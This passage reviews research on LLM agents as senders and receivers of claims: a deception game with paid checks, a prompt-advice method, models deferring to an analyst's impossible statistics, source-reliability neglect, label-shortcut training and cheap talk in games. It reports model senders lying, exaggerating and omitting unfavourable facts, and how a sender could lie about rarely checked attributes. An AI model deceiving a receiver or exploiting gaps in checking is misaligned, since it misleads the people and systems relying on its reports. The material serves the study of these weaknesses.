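The sender knows the true values of 12 attributes, or 24 in a larger version, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The receiver can check half of them but has no way to check the rest. In the recruitment setting, for example, a screener can check an applicant's work authorization and coding-test score, but not their teamwork. The other two settings, medical insurance claims and used-car listings, follow the same rules.

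The sender states values for as many attributes as it likes, truthfully or not, and pays a small fee for each. It also writes a short persuasive note. The receiver then buys checks one at a time, up to a limit of two to four in the smaller version and three to eight in the larger one. Some checks are unreliable. Some attributes are correlated, so checking one can also give evidence about others. Finally, the receiver estimates every attribute, including any the sender left out.

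The receiver's score is its accuracy, from 0 to 1, minus what it spent on checks. For some attributes, the sender gains when the receiver's estimate is accurate, and for others when the estimate is high. Both sides know these incentives. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender earns nothing for persuasion in that round, and the receiver gets an accuracy score of 1.

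Under this penalty, even occasional checks could deter lying. Suppose an honest message would earn the sender 0.60 and a single unchecked lie would earn 0.70. If the receiver checks the false claim with probability q, the lie earns 0.70 × (1 − q) on average, which is more than honesty earns only if q is below one in seven. If senders expect checks, a check can therefore be worth more than the error it corrects, because the prospect of being checked also deters lies.

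Five models, all now superseded, played both roles against one another for 90 rounds per pairing. The table shows average results for the smaller version.

| Model | Score as sender | Score as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Spent on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
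| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |

The receivers were almost equally accurate, so their scores differed mainly because of what they spent. GPT-4.1 mini would have scored higher by guessing without buying any checks. The same was true in the larger version, where accuracy ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77, while spending ranged from 0.20 to 0.74. The tournament had no receiver that never checked anything, but one would have beaten all five in the smaller version if it could exceed 0.56 accuracy using only the claims and the known patterns.

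Receivers also rejected true claims. GPT-5 mini rejected claims about attributes that carried 56% of the total weight in its score, and about two-fifths of that weight was on attributes whose claims were true. For Grok, that share was about a quarter. GPT-5 mini still had the highest score, partly because it spent the least on checks.

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are largely opposites. The evidence for this is weak because there were only five models, and one did badly at both. That lying improved scores so little is more interesting. GPT-4.1 mini never made a false claim, though it left out about half of the attributes by weight, and its score as a sender was only 0.06 below Kimi's.

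The researchers changed the rules for Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver to see how checking affects what senders do. When the receiver couldn't check anything and claims were free, Grok lied and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about anything Grok mentioned, lying nearly disappeared, but Grok left out more of the unfavourable facts. A receiver with good checks should therefore pay more attention to what a sender doesn't mention.

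### Learning from the best receiver

Mahmud and colleagues tried to improve receivers with a method called Tournament Oracle Policy Distillation, or TOPD. Despite the name, it does not retrain the model. It turns the tournament records into advice that goes in the receiver's prompt, in four steps:

1. For each round and sender, a program finds which of the five receivers scored highest against that sender's message.
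2. It ranks these rounds by how well the sender did and favours those with the most successful senders, so that the advice reflects difficult opponents.
3. It calculates how often the winning receivers checked each attribute when the sender had made a claim about it, and how much they spent on average.
4. It adds these figures to the receiver's prompt, with a spending limit 25% above the winners' average.

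The researchers tested TOPD on Grok, which was accurate but spent too much. They measured robustness by regret, which is how far a receiver's score falls short of the best receiver's score in the same rounds. For each receiver, they used the average regret against the sender for which that average was highest.

| Change with TOPD | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | −5.1% | −23.6% |
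| Receiver's score | +0.8% | +6.5% |
| Spending on checks | −3.1% | −18.7% |

In the larger version, a 6.5% rise takes Grok's score from 0.50 to about 0.53, still below the 0.56 and 0.57 that GPT-5 mini and Gemini achieved without advice. Mahmud and colleagues say the savings did not harm accuracy, but their figures suggest a small loss, because Grok saved about 0.05 on checks in the larger version while its score rose by only about 0.03.

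The gain may not hold against unfamiliar senders. The researchers tested the new prompt only on the original messages from the five senders whose rounds had supplied the advice, so senders had no chance to respond to the change. A sender that noticed which attributes the receiver rarely checked could lie about those. Varying the checks at random would make that harder, but the receiver would sometimes buy a less useful check.

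### Noticing a flaw and ignoring it

Some checks take almost no effort, because the claim itself contains the evidence against it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models use such evidence. A model reads a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, then gives its own estimate. The chats are about customer retention, returns on advertising or the prevalence of a disease.

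One source, an analyst, sometimes just states a figure and sometimes describes how it was calculated. The description can be sensible or irrelevant jargon, and it can come with valid statistics or none. In one version, the analyst describes a sensible method but gives impossible statistics. For example, the analyst says that 75% of customers stayed, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customers. A sample that size would give an interval of about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require around eight million customers.

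When the researchers showed six models the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review, each identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. They did worse on the other topics. In the advertising chat, the analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions, seven of which saw the advertisements. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14, so the method the analyst used can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. No model caught this error more than 23% of the time. The models also criticized every valid claim, so their reviews were informative only when they named the specific flaw.

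In the group chat, the researchers measured the analyst's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's figure − others' average)

An influence of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst. In one chat, the others averaged about 82% and the analyst said 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval was suspiciously narrow, but then settled on 52–55%, an influence of roughly 0.86.

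When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to a sensible method increased the analyst's influence. Impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much, although they should not have increased it at all. In their written reasoning, the models questioned the impossible interval in the retention chat between 12% and 29% of the time, and the flaws in the other two chats less than 7% of the time. When they questioned the interval, they still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of cases.

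Measurements inside two open models suggest why. When a model read the claim alone, a simple classifier trained on its internal activity could distinguish valid statistics from invalid ones. In the group chat, the same kind of classifier did no better than chance, though another could still detect whether the method sounded appropriate. There, the models seem to represent whether a source sounds analytical but not whether its numbers are possible.

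Pradhan and Goley then added instructions. A general request to think critically had almost no effect. The next table shows the analyst's influence under two more specific instructions. The first number in each cell is for impossible statistics and the second is for valid ones.

| Model | No instruction | Told to verify statistics | Told exactly which checks to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
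| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that instructions produce blanket scepticism. That fits the middle column, where most models trusted even valid statistics less, and only Opus became much better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. The last column is somewhat more encouraging than they suggest. The gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models, and GPT-5.4 trusted valid statistics almost as much as before. But three of the models trusted impossible statistics about as much as before, or more. The instruction also named the exact flaw in advance, which a real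 user could rarely do.

An instruction to be sceptical can therefore make an agent trust every source less, including honest ones. Anyone who uses such an instruction should test it on good evidence as well as bad. A more promising approach is to review each claim separately before the agent sees the whole discussion, and to use an ordinary program for the arithmetic, such as recomputing a confidence interval from the sample size. Pradhan and Goley did not test this approach, and it would catch only flaws that someone had thought to write a check for.

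### Rating a source and then ignoring the rating

Models treat information about a source's reliability in much the same way. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 older models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site had given a different answer. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable of two sites 51% or 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored reliability.

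The models had some idea of which sites were reliable. When asked to rate the sites, they gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.41 with expert-based ones. Asking the models to rate a site before revising their answers helped a little, raising the correlation between the site's reliability and the size of the revision from about 0.03 to 0.09. Telling the models to weigh old and new evidence in proportion to its reliability also made them more sensitive to the source. But it made them revise too much overall, so they abandoned correct answers more often.

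Even an explicit warning may not stop an agent from trusting an unreliable source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers told two models that a source of hints on multiple-choice questions was right 0% of the time. The models still moved towards the answers it suggested, when they should have ruled them out.

### Training models to discount a source

Training might help if instructions don't work. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) studied models that decide whether evidence supports a claim. Each piece of evidence had a label rating its source as high or low in trust. The researchers wanted the labels to affect a model's confidence and whether it asked for more evidence, but not its verdict, because someone could tamper with the labels.

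One experiment swapped the high-trust and low-trust source labels and left the evidence unchanged. The models' confidence and requests for more evidence nearly always moved in the intended direction. But on the main set of claims, the swap also changed 7.6% of confident verdicts for an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 10.5% for an untrained 8-billion-parameter one. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts, raised the larger model's figure to 15.0%. This is probably partly because every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, so a model could earn rewards by relying on the label.

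Stating the rule in the prompt made things worse. For the smaller model after ordinary training, it raised the share of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 20.0%. Most of these verdicts changed to or from "not enough information", which is consistent with the prompt's additional advice not to commit when all the evidence came from low-trust sources.

To address this, the researchers showed the model each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, and rewarded it for giving the same verdict both times. This reduced the smaller model's changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8%. Its accuracy on unaltered evidence was 62.3%, compared with 61.7% after ordinary training. The improvement was statistically significant in four of six settings. The method had no detectable effect in the larger model.

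Whether these are the right verdicts to discourage depends on how the labels are assigned. If a trustworthy organization assigns them, an agent is right to become less certain when all its evidence comes from poor sources, and sometimes to withhold judgement. Switching from "true" to "false" because of a label is much harder to defend, and the training did not reduce those reversals in either model.

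Training against persuasion carries a similar risk. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes training examples in which someone argues for a wrong answer and the model names the rhetorical tactic and keeps its correct answer. A model trained only on such examples might learn to reject every argument, including valid corrections. To prevent this, the training set would also need cases where the model starts out wrong and the other party corrects it.

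### What agents lose by ignoring talk

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, measured how free, non-binding messages affect games between small language models. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each game, a model played ten rounds against a copy of itself, and both agents chose action A or B at the same time in every round. In half of the 19,200 games, each agent first sent its opponent a one-sentence message, which its action could contradict.

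The four games ranged from Harmony, where both agents do best by always choosing A, to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent gains by choosing B but both would be better off if both chose A. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Average payoffs were 0.4 to 1.0 points per round higher with messages, depending on the game, on a scale from 0 to 5.

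Much of the gain came from stopping agents from switching between A and B every round. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents did this, often in step with their partner. In Harmony, a pair that alternates in step earns 5 points each in one round and nothing in the next, while a pair that stays with A earns 5 each every round. Messages nearly always stopped this switching in two of the models and had smaller effects in the other two. In 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, messages made behaviour significantly less stable.

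The experiment measured whether agents kept to an action, not whether their messages were true. Some of the benefit may not have come from the messages' content. When Lorè and colleagues replayed single decisions with different text in the prompt, a real message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, and an unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. For another model, Falcon, unrelated text worked as well as a real message. None of the agents had instructions to deceive, so the results can't show how a receiver would fare if it believed a hostile partner.

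They still give agents a reason not to ignore talk when both sides can gain from coordinating. In Stag Hunt, one of the four games, this can require little trust. If both agents choose A, each gets 5 points, and if both choose B, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Choosing A is better whenever the chance that the partner chooses A is above one in three. Suppose an agent puts that chance at 25% and then reads "I will choose A". If it believes a partner who will choose A is only twice as likely to send this message as one who won't, the chance rises to 40%. The agent should now choose A, although it still thinks its partner will probably choose B.
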